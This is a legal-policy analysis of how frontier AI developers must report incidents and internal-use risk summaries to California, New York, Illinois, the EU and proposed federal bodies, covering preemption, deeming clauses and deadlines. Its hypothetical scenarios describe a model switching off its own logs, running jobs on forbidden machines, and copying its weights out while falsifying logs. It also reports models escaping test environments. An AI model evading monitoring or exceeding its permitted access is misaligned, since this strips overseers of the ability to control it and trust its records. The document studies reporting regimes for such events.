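# Filing frontier AI reports with one national office or with state, federal and foreign governments in parallel

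## What frontier AI developers report, and ways to divide the reports among governments

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each passed a law requiring companies that build the most capable AI models to report to government some of their accidents and some of the risks they find in their own models. As of 4 December 2026, no US federal statute had replaced the state laws, so a company may have to report one accident to several offices. Legislators disagree about whether to keep this arrangement or have companies send all reports to one national office.

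The American laws apply to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large" frontier developers have heavier duties. In California and New York, these are developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million.

Suppose such a company keeps its newest model in-house, where the model writes code and runs experiments for the company's researchers. An engineer finds that for the past week the model has been switching off the logs on its own jobs and running some of them on machines that its operators had put off limits. No customer has ever used the model, and nobody is hurt. The company stops the jobs and then has to work out which governments to tell. These are the candidates:

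- The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) takes reports through a confidential online portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes.
- The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) will house a new office for the purpose, which developers' fees will pay for, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*; New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.
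- In Illinois there are two recipients, the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives serious-incident reports on general-purpose AI models.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body in the US Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements, so a developer might tell it about the escape as a matter of cooperation.

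Whether each government has a right to hear about this event depends on how its own law defines a reportable incident. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so the escape alone would not qualify. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can qualify without any injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Whether the event must be reported would therefore depend partly on whether switching off a log counts as deception, which the company's lawyers would argue about.

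### The documents

The lawyers are arguing over the critical safety incident report, which a developer files after an event such as loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The report is short. California asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the same four items for Illinois.

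Large developers send the government internal-use risk summaries on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Each one covers the developer's assessment of whether its own use of its models could lead to a catastrophe. In California, they are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The company in the example might have sent one six weeks before the escape, with its judgement of how likely the model was to get round its overseers.

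Both are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. The legislature's reason was that publishing them could endanger people or hamper officials dealing with an incident. Cal OES must also restrict the internal-use material to staff with a specific need to see it.

The other two documents are public. A frontier AI framework is a standing document that explains how a large developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A transparency report describes one model's intended uses, the restrictions that apply and, if the developer is large, the findings of its risk assessments. New York asks for the same two documents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Developers may black out trade secrets and security-sensitive passages before publishing.

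Neither public document contains much about research inside the company. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party other than an outside tester. It therefore never has to publish one for a model it keeps inside the company, however heavily it uses that model. The framework does have to cover internal use, and Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) point out in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* that in both states this includes models that a company runs only for itself. But the framework describes methods, and the developer writes it in advance. A reader could not learn from it that a particular model evaded its controls in a particular week, and might well not learn that the model exists.

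Governments learn about internal AI research mainly through incident reports and internal-use summaries. They can also learn about it from employees, but only if someone decides to speak up. California's law protects safety staff who go to the state Attorney General or to a federal authority.

Phillips-Robins and Singer observe that neither the California law nor the New York one provides a framework for analysing incidents or internal-use reports, and that it is unclear what governments should do with the reports they receive. This is a problem for every position in the debate, because sending reports to one office or to several doesn't ensure that anyone uses them.

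### Four arrangements

Existing laws and proposals offer four ways to spread these documents among governments:

- Parallel filing: the developer reports the same event separately to every government that requires it. From January 2027, for example, a company with a qualifying incident will file once with Cal OES and once with DFS.
- State filing with a deeming clause: the state keeps its reporting duty but treats compliance with another government's rule as compliance with its own. Cal OES, for example, may designate a federal incident-reporting rule at least as strict as California's, and a developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state.
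- One federal recipient that passes on copies: under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), for example, a bill and not yet law, developers would report to the Commerce Department, and any state attorney general who opted in would receive the reports too.
- One federal recipient that displaces the states: President Trump's executive order of December 2025, for example, directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a reporting and disclosure standard whose purpose is to override state laws.

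Phillips-Robins and Singer think the FCC, which has never regulated AI developers in this way, probably lacks the legal authority to override the states. A draft statute by Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy, offers a fuller example. It would set a single national framework for developers' duties and leave the states their power over how people use AI and over general law such as contract and consumer protection.

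The FRONTIER Act falls under two of the headings because it would both pass on copies of reports and displace state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, describes a ban on state incident-reporting duties and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Passing on copies determines who can see a report, while displacing state laws determines who can require one, so Congress could do either without the other.

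### Preemption

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and the main difficulty is deciding when a federal law has displaced a state one. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two kinds. In express preemption, Congress writes into the statute that states may not regulate some matter. In implied preemption, a court infers this from what the statute does. The court may find that federal regulation is so thorough that it covers the whole field, as with nuclear safety, or that the two laws conflict, either because a company cannot obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

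A company can send one report to Washington and another to Sacramento, though doing so is tedious, so a challenger to the state rules would struggle to argue that companies cannot obey both laws. The stronger argument is that Congress wanted one uniform system and that state filings frustrate it, which is a recognised ground for preemption. The outcome would still be hard to predict. The Supreme Court has at times presumed that federal law leaves the states' traditional powers alone unless Congress clearly meant otherwise, but the Congressional Research Service describes the Court's use of that presumption as inconsistent. Drafters who want to remove the state duties therefore have good reason to write an express preemption clause.

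Preemption can also set a floor or a ceiling. A federal floor displaces only weaker state rules, while a federal ceiling bars states from going further than the federal rule. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law nonprofit, cites the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor because states may set stricter water standards than the federal one, but not weaker ones. According to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy (2022), a statute creates a floor by combining an express preemption clause with a "savings clause" that preserves stricter state laws.

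A "federal standard" could be a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in place, or a ceiling, which overrides them. The choice affects how many reports a developer files. For example, if a federal rule requires a report within three days, and a state requires one within a day and also covers near misses, the developer files twice under a floor but once under a ceiling.

California's SB 53 stops the state's cities and counties from making their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, though California would prefer that Congress not preempt state rules in the same way.

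A deeming clause can spare developers from double filing just as preemption would, but it leaves the decision to the state instead of Congress. The state chooses which federal rule is good enough, and it can reverse that choice.

### Duplicated and divided reports

Developers that report to more than one government may send each government the full reports, or divide the reports so that each sees only a part. The phrase "reporting to several governments" can easily describe both arrangements, but they have nearly opposite strengths and weaknesses.

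Suppose that the company whose model escaped had rated such an escape as unlikely in its summary six weeks earlier, and that a rival company had a similar escape the month before.

When reports are duplicated, every recipient has the summary and both incident reports, so any one of them can notice that the rating was wrong and that two companies have the same problem. If DFS is short of staff that month, Cal OES may still catch it. However, duplication also means repeated paperwork for the developer and more places from which a confidential document can leak.

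Dividing the reports splits these facts among different offices. If one agency takes incident reports and another takes summaries, the first sees two escapes but does not know that anyone had thought them unlikely. The second has a reassuring rating and nothing in its files that contradicts it. If the two companies instead report to different governments, each government sees one strange event and may well attribute it to one company's carelessness. Extra staff would not help, because no office has all the facts. Dividing the reports does have the advantage that a leak from one office exposes less.

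Several recipients may catch more problems than one if they all get the same reports, but if the reports are divided among them, each may see too little to recognize a pattern. Evaluating either claim therefore requires knowing which documents each recipient gets.

Real laws mix the two approaches, as Illinois does within its state government. According to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers send the same incident reports to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General, but send internal-use summaries only to the agency. The Attorney General therefore has no summaries to compare with the incident reports.

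Parallel filing can divide reports as well as duplicate them. A developer could comply with every law and still give each government a different set of facts, because the laws differ in their definitions and geographic reach. If the FRONTIER Act became law and California's law survived alongside it, the Commerce Department would receive reports of any loss of control, with or without an injury, but Cal OES might receive no report of the same event. New York's law covers only models that a company develops or operates at least partly in New York, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, and California's has no such limit.

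Forwarding copies is the least burdensome way to get reports to several governments, since the developer writes only one report. What each government receives depends on which documents the forwarding covers. The FRONTIER Act's opt-in covers both incident reports and internal-use summaries, but only an attorney general who signed up would receive them. California's law lets state officials send incident reports to the federal government, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries, so a federal office that relied on California's copies could learn of the escape and never see the rating that preceded it. A government that relies on copies also depends on the first office to send them promptly and in full.

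Reports could also be divided under a national system. Congress could send incident reports to one federal agency and internal-use summaries to another, leaving each with only one kind of report, as if they had been split between two states. It could also require only incident reports and bar the states from requiring either kind. The summaries would then reach no government unless a developer chose to send them.

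## Reports that California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require

California's reporting duties have applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's start on 1 January 2027. The European Union's began in August 2025, although the European Commission could not fine developers for ignoring them until August 2026.

The American laws share most of their wording. Governor Hochul of New York signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the RAISE Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*. European legislators wrote their rules separately and defined "incident" differently.

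The comparison below follows the official texts. The state texts are California's SB 53; New York's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act; and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted). The European texts are the AI Act and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can meet the Act's duties.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
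|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports incidents | Frontier developers (over 10^26 operations) | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same as California | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (presumed above 10^25 operations) |
| Stolen weights | Only if death or bodily injury results | As California | As California | Yes, under the Code |
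| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | As California | As California | Only if it leads to a listed harm or a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | As California | As California | No separate deadline |
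| Recipient | Cal OES | An office within DFS | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts | No equivalent |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt | Exempt | Officials must protect trade secrets and security |
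| Onward sharing | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Any governmental entity | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | National authorities; foreign regulators that have confidentiality agreements |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
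| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 (frameworks and audits from 2028) | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |

### Injury as a condition for reporting

All three states list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them out of the company, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
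- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

New York and Illinois copied California's injury condition word for word, so a criminal group could hold a complete copy of a frontier model for months without the developer having to report to any of the three states.

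California legislators narrowed SB 53 late in the process. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that amendments in September 2025 left four types of reportable incident, three of which require that injury or death has already happened. That slightly overstates the point, because one of the three, harm from a catastrophic risk, also covers property damage of more than $1 billion. SB 53 defines these incidents again in its part on employee protections, where a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property, but the drafters didn't use that wider wording for the filing duty.

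If a human intruder stole a model worth more than $1 billion, the theft alone would not count as a catastrophe. The statutes do count intangible property, but the loss has to arise from an incident in which the model itself does something on a short list, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control. A fall in the company's share price doesn't count as a loss.

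Deception is the only trigger that requires no harm, and the developer is the first to judge whether catastrophic risk has materially risen. If the developer decides that the risk has not risen materially, it files nothing, and the state has no list of the cases the developer chose not to report.

This gap became a political issue in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organizations. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack, which Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI also asked for amendments. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's proposal that developers be required to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get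 past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. Requiring developers to report such events to the state, as well as monitor for them, would need a further change to the definition.

In September, Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how to widen the definition of reportable incidents to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November, his office announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But the injury condition will remain until the legislature amends the statute.

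California's annual review of the law will not remove the condition. Starting by 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend updates to certain definitions each year, but its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists only three: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". If California changed any of these and the other two states did not, a company could become a frontier developer in one state but not in another.

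### Companies that must file

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the three states reserve their civil penalties for large developers. So a company with a model above the computing threshold and $400 million in revenue would break the law by hiding an incident, but would not be fined under it. This might matter little while the most capable models come from very rich companies, but would matter more if a well-funded laboratory trained a frontier model before it had much revenue.

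For large developers, the three states' maximum fines for a first missed report total $3 million. Only the attorney general of each state can sue for that state's fine. The European maximum for a company with $20 billion in worldwide turnover would be $600 million.

New York and Illinois, unlike California, will also require large developers to register before any incident occurs. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's owners and three contact people, and the developer must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. A developer can be penalized $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement. Both states will publish a list of the companies that have filed statements, but the lists will not show which companies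 have reported an incident.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it has no revenue test. A model between the two thresholds can therefore require a report to the EU but none to California, New York or Illinois. The reverse can happen with a model that stays inside the company, because the American laws cover a model from the start of its training, while the AI Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the European market. The Act's recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

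### Deadlines

New York Governor Kathy Hochul's proposal, like California's law, gave companies 15 days to report an incident and required a report only if the incident had definitely happened. Legislative leaders got the deadline shortened to 72 hours and the requirement extended to cases where a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

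The states also count their reporting deadlines from different points. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident. New York counts from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company that had reasonable grounds to believe on Monday that an incident had occurred, and confirmed it the following week, might try to count from the confirmation. Illinois left out the wording about determination, so the company would have to count from Monday there.

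All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Read literally, this rule has a gap, because the event must already be a critical safety incident, and a theft of weights becomes one only after somebody has died or been hurt. A developer that learned that thieves were about to use its model against a hospital would not, on the wording alone, have to warn anyone under these statutes, though it would be reckless to keep quiet. The rule works properly when a model has deceived its developer, or when one injury has happened and more seem likely.

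The California and New York laws also leave it unclear whether the emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. Both make the ordinary deadline "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which a company could read as removing the need for a second filing. The Illinois law has no such phrase, so a developer there must file both.

In the states, a developer that learns more after its first filing "may" send an amended report but does not have to. With a 72-hour deadline, a company will often have to file before it knows how an intruder got in or what a model did. If it sends nothing more, the state's record will stay incomplete.

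### Internal-use summaries

New York and Illinois use California's default of one summary every three months. A developer that wants a different schedule in California only has to choose a reasonable one and tell Cal OES in writing, but it needs the agreement of New York's office or the Illinois agency to change the schedule in those states.

The developer must summarize "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the duty applies only if it has made one. California and New York mostly close this gap by requiring large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess that risk, and to comply with it. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 1 January 2028, so throughout 2027 it will require summaries of assessments without requiring the assessments themselves. Companies that already make them for California will presumably send Illinois the same text.

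Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. California and New York have no such requirement. Developers must send a redacted copy of the auditor's report to the agency and the Attorney General within 30 days of receiving it. Officials there could then compare a developer's account of its internal controls with the auditor's findings.

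The EU has no equivalent of the quarterly summary. The closest document is the Model Report under the Code, in which a developer explains to the AI Office how it has assessed and reduced the systemic risks of a model it is bringing to market. There may never be a Model Report for a model that the developer only uses internally.

### Who can see a report

California law allows Cal OES and the Attorney General to send incident reports to the legislature and the Governor, but does not require it. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. CalMatters (2025) reported that legislators and the Governor would receive these reports, which the public cannot request, possibly with redactions. The law guarantees the legislature only an annual report of anonymized, aggregated information. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, New York's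 on 1 January 2028 and Illinois's on 1 January 2029. Because there are so few frontier developers, an annual report can hardly describe an incident in useful detail without revealing which developer was involved.

The states differ more over sharing with other governments. California and Illinois allow incident reports to go to the federal government and to state agencies, but neither names the governments of other states. California's phrase "appropriate state agencies" doesn't naturally include them, though it might be stretched to do so. New York's office may, at its discretion, send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase wide enough to include Cal OES, the Commerce Department or the AI Office. It must also consider sending them to New York's own Attorney General. Under the present laws, the New York office is therefore the best placed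 to assemble the complete set of documents for several governments.

The copies may not stay confidential, though. New York exempts the reports it passes on from its own public-records law, but it cannot exempt a copy in Washington from the federal one, so officials there would have to rely on federal exemptions such as the one for trade secrets. New York's law also has a small drafting error, because the exemption for internal-use reports refers to section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the exemption therefore doesn't cover the summaries, but a court would probably see what the legislature meant.

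Illinois developers send internal-use summaries only to the agency, but the confidentiality clause requires both the agency and the Attorney General to restrict access to them. This suggests that the drafters expected some summaries to reach the Attorney General.

New York's office can also add to its own requirements. It may make rules to implement the law and may consider further reporting duties, including for information gathered after an incident. California gave Cal OES no comparable power. The reporting section of California's law authorizes regulations only for accepting federal reporting rules in place of the state's. The two laws, now similar, could therefore diverge without a vote in either legislature.

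### Reporting to the EU AI Office

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and to report them "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities, though the article doesn't specify when that is appropriate. Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, a separate article will require providers of those systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices, to report serious incidents to national market surveillance authorities. After an accident with a product built on a frontier model, the model's developer and the product's provider could then have to report to different levels of government.

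The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code attaches deadlines for the first report, which run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
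- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights or a model copying its own weights out
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental-rights duties.

It is enough that the developer suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was the cause.

The Code sets a deadline for reporting stolen weights, but the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention them. A developer that has signed the Code has committed to report a theft within five days. One that has not signed must show by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55, and it could argue that a theft without consequences is not yet a serious incident. The Commission might answer that losing the weights is serious harm to property. I expect most companies would file anyway, because they risk a large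 fine if they guess wrong.

The Code also requires the developer to update its report at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office would eventually receive a root cause analysis, which no state requires.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and test a model itself. It can also ask a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider if it doesn't comply. None of the three state laws lets the recipient of a report order a model off the market. The Commission may share confidential information with foreign regulators only under an agreement that keeps it confidential, and it is unclear whether a state office such as Cal OES could make such an agreement.

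### The California portal and the missing count

Cal OES runs its portal through its cybersecurity centre. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal, and large developers use it to submit their internal-use summaries. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page repeats the statute's wording on the summaries and has no guidance on borderline incidents.

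The page does not give the number of filings. California's tracker of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no incident report from Cal OES as of August 2026, but the first is not due until 1 January 2027.

Even that report may not reveal much. It has to cover the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, but not the internal-use summaries, so the number of summaries could stay unknown. Because of the injury condition, the report could also show zero incidents for a year in which weights were stolen and models escaped, if nobody was physically hurt.

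### Weights stolen on 1 March 2027

Suppose that at 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, a large developer finds that the weights of its newest model have left the company. The developer released the model in Europe in 2026, runs it partly in New York and has signed the Code. The reports it must file depend on what else has happened, so the table gives three scenarios. In the second, the company concludes the same morning that the model's deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

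| | An intruder copied the weights; nobody is hurt | The model copied its own weights out and falsified logs to hide it | An intruder copied the weights; at 09:00 on 10 March the company learns that a death has resulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No report | Cal OES, by 16 March | Cal OES, by 25 March |
| New York | No report | DFS office, by 09:00 on 4 March | DFS office, by 09:00 on 13 March |
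| Illinois | No report | Agency and Attorney General, by 09:00 on 4 March | Agency and Attorney General, by 09:00 on 13 March |
| European Union | AI Office, by 6 March | AI Office, by 6 March | AI Office, by 6 March for the theft and by 20 March for the death |

In the simplest case, an American company whose American model is stolen must report the theft to the European Union but not to California, New York or Illinois. The company could voluntarily tell the states or the FBI, and other laws might apply if the intruder also took personal data. Adding more states with the same definition of a reportable incident would not have produced any more reports.

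In the version with a death, the state deadlines run from 10 March because the theft was not a critical safety incident before then. New York and Illinois might not receive a report until 12 days after the company discovered the theft, and California might not receive one until 24 days after. If the company thought more deaths were imminent, it would have until 09:00 on 11 March to warn the police or another suitable authority.

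In the middle version, the company has to report a single event to five recipients by three different deadlines. Much of the text can be the same, since New York asks for the same four items as California and Illinois. The company would still have to adapt several facts:

- **When it knew.** California needs the time of discovery. For New York and Illinois, the company has to work out when it had enough evidence for a reasonable belief, which may be earlier than the moment an engineer was sure.
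- **Why the event qualifies.** The state reports have to explain how the model deceived its developer and why this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The European report can treat the same event as a cybersecurity breach and need not establish deception.
- **Where the model runs.** This decides whether New York's law applies at all.
- **What happened in detail.** The Code asks for the chain of events, the harm and who suffered it, the model's role, the company's response and what it recommends that the authorities do. A short statement written for Cal OES would not cover all of this.

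The company also has to keep the versions of its report consistent. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that told New York the risk had materially risen but played it down to California would risk enforcement if the two states' offices compared reports, though neither law requires them to.

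## State clauses that accept a federal report instead

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each contain a deeming clause, which lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule. The clauses differ, so the same federal rule could satisfy California's clause but not New York's.

### California's clause

The clause is in subdivisions (h) to (j) of section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack, a legal database, reproduces. It works in five steps:

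1. Cal OES may adopt a regulation designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document. It is free not to.
2. The federal document has to pass two tests. Its standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.
3. A developer that wants to rely on the document declares this to Cal OES.
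4. The state then treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13, to the extent that it meets the federal standard.
5. The arrangement ends when the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer passes the tests.

Cal OES appears not to have designated a federal standard yet. In August 2026, its reporting page named none and linked to the state portal. The office has had little to choose from, since the main federal reporting proposals are still bills. The New York and Illinois clauses don't take effect until 1 January 2027.

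The federal rule does not have to provide for any report to California. A developer relying on a rule that didn't could send its incident reports only to the federal government. Cal OES's annual report would then omit those incidents, because it covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. If the report listed no incidents that year, a legislator would not know whether none had occurred or developers had reported them elsewhere.

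California could still punish a developer for missing one of those reports. Once a developer has made its declaration, failing to meet the federal standard violates California law, so the state Attorney General could sue a large developer over a report that California would never have received. McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* points out that the matching provision in Illinois might let the state enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. The power would be hard to use. California would first have to learn of the incident, perhaps from an employee or from a member of the public using the portal. It would then have to establish that the developer had not reported it to the federal agency, which might refuse to confirm this.

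A voluntary federal standard can become legally binding because guidance documents qualify. Suppose CAISI published guidance that developers should report escaped models within five days. Federal law wouldn't require developers to follow it, but if Cal OES designated it and a developer declared that it would rely on the guidance, reporting on the sixth day would break California law. Federal agencies can also rewrite guidance much faster than Congress can amend a statute. If CAISI later extended the deadline to thirty days, Cal OES would have to revoke its designation, but the clause sets no time limit for doing so. Until Cal OES did so, a developer could probably follow the weaker version, unless the regulation had specified the original text.

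Following the federal standard counts as compliance only with section 22757.13, which covers incidents. A developer would still have to send the internal-use risk summaries required by section 22757.12(d), which Cal OES quotes on its page, and publish its frameworks and transparency reports.

A developer can withdraw its declaration at any time, without a notice period. On a literal reading, a company that discovered a theft of model weights on Monday could withdraw on Tuesday, before a 72-hour federal deadline expired. It would then return to California's 15-day deadline, or have no duty to report at all if nobody was hurt. A binding federal rule would still apply as federal law, so this loophole matters mostly where the designated document is guidance.

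### New York and Illinois

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a federal rule that qualifies? | No | No | Apparently yes |
| Method | Regulation | Regulation | Notice on the agency's website |
| Test for incident reporting | Substantially equivalent or stricter | Same | Same |
| Further tests | Aimed at catastrophic risk | Same | Deals with catastrophic risk in an equivalent way; requires independent audits |
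| State duties that the federal filing satisfies | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard |
| Copy to the state | No | Yes, at the same time as the federal filing | No |
| Internal-use summaries | Still due | Still due | Unclear |
| Missing the federal standard breaks state law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New York's clause, in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), follows most of California's wording but adds the duty to send copies of every incident report that the federal standard requires. If that standard is broader than New York's own law, the DFS office will learn of incidents that the state could not otherwise require anyone to report.

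The federal filing satisfies only subdivision 3 of New York's section, which contains the 72-hour and 24-hour rules. It would not cover the internal-use summaries in subdivision 2, or any further reports the office requires under the rulemaking power in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). New York's duties apply in addition to duties under other laws, as IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, explains. A federal report therefore doesn't satisfy the state until the office has designated the federal rule and the developer has made its declaration.

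Illinois sets stricter tests for accepting a federal rule. Under the "Interoperability" section of the engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly, a version that predates final passage, the emergency management agency "shall designate" federal rules that qualify. A developer could argue that the agency must therefore designate any rule that passes. But few rules would pass, because the federal rule must also require independent audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster confirms that the enacted law kept this condition. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the other two states' clauses cover only incident reporting, whereas a federal rule has to match Illinois's requirements on risk assessment and audits too.

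If a federal rule did pass, it might relieve developers of more obligations in Illinois than elsewhere. The Illinois bill would treat a developer that follows the federal rule as complying with "this Act", rather than with the incident-reporting section alone. A broad reading would let the developer stop sending internal-use summaries to Illinois even if the federal rule had no equivalent. Morrison Foerster reads the clause more narrowly, as compliance with the "corresponding requirements" of the Act, so the developer could stop sending the summaries only if the federal rule required similar ones. The narrower reading fits better with the words "to the extent that", but a company could make a reasonable case for the broader one.

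None of the three clauses accepts a report filed with another state or a foreign government. Filing a report with DFS does not meet a developer's duty to report to Cal OES, even if the two reports would be identical. If all three states designated the same federal rule, a developer could replace its state incident reports with one federal report and a copy for New York. It would still have to report separately to the EU AI Office.

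### Three candidates for the equivalence test

None of the states defines "substantially equivalent", so an agency would have to decide, for example, whether covering more incidents can make up for a longer deadline. The standard can also change when a state amends its own law. California's injury condition makes its rule easier for a federal rule to match. If the legislature removes that condition, a federal rule that has it would stop qualifying, and Cal OES would have to revoke the federal rule's designation.

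#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, should qualify under the California and New York clauses. It requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and a warning to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It lists incidents under the same four headings as the states do, but counts stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. That makes it much stricter than California's rule and at least as strict as New York's.

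The bill lets the Commerce Department later raise the computing threshold above 10^26 operations. If it did, some developers covered by state law would no longer have to report to the federal government, and the states would have to reconsider their designations.

The outcome in Illinois is harder to predict. Its test calls for audits of a developer's risk assessments and of its "critical safety incident reporting". The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an auditor each year, but only to check compliance with the developer's own framework. That framework must cover identifying and responding to incidents, but not filing reports about them. A strict official could find that the bill fails the test for this reason. But the audits Illinois requires of developers don't cover the incident-reporting section of its law either, and they don't begin until 2028. The test therefore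 seems to require more of a federal rule than Illinois requires of developers, and the agency would have good reason to read "substantially equivalent" generously.

This matters only if Congress drops the bill's ban on state incident-reporting duties, because the ban would leave no state duty for the federal report to satisfy.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to report to the Commerce Department. Rep. Moran introduced it on 25 June 2026, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026).

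The bill's seven-day deadline is stricter than California's 15 days but more than twice as long as the 72 hours that New York and Illinois allow, so it is hard to see how those two states could call it substantially equivalent. The Commerce Department could fix this itself, because the bill lets it set a shorter deadline for the first report. Illinois would still reject the bill because it doesn't require audits.

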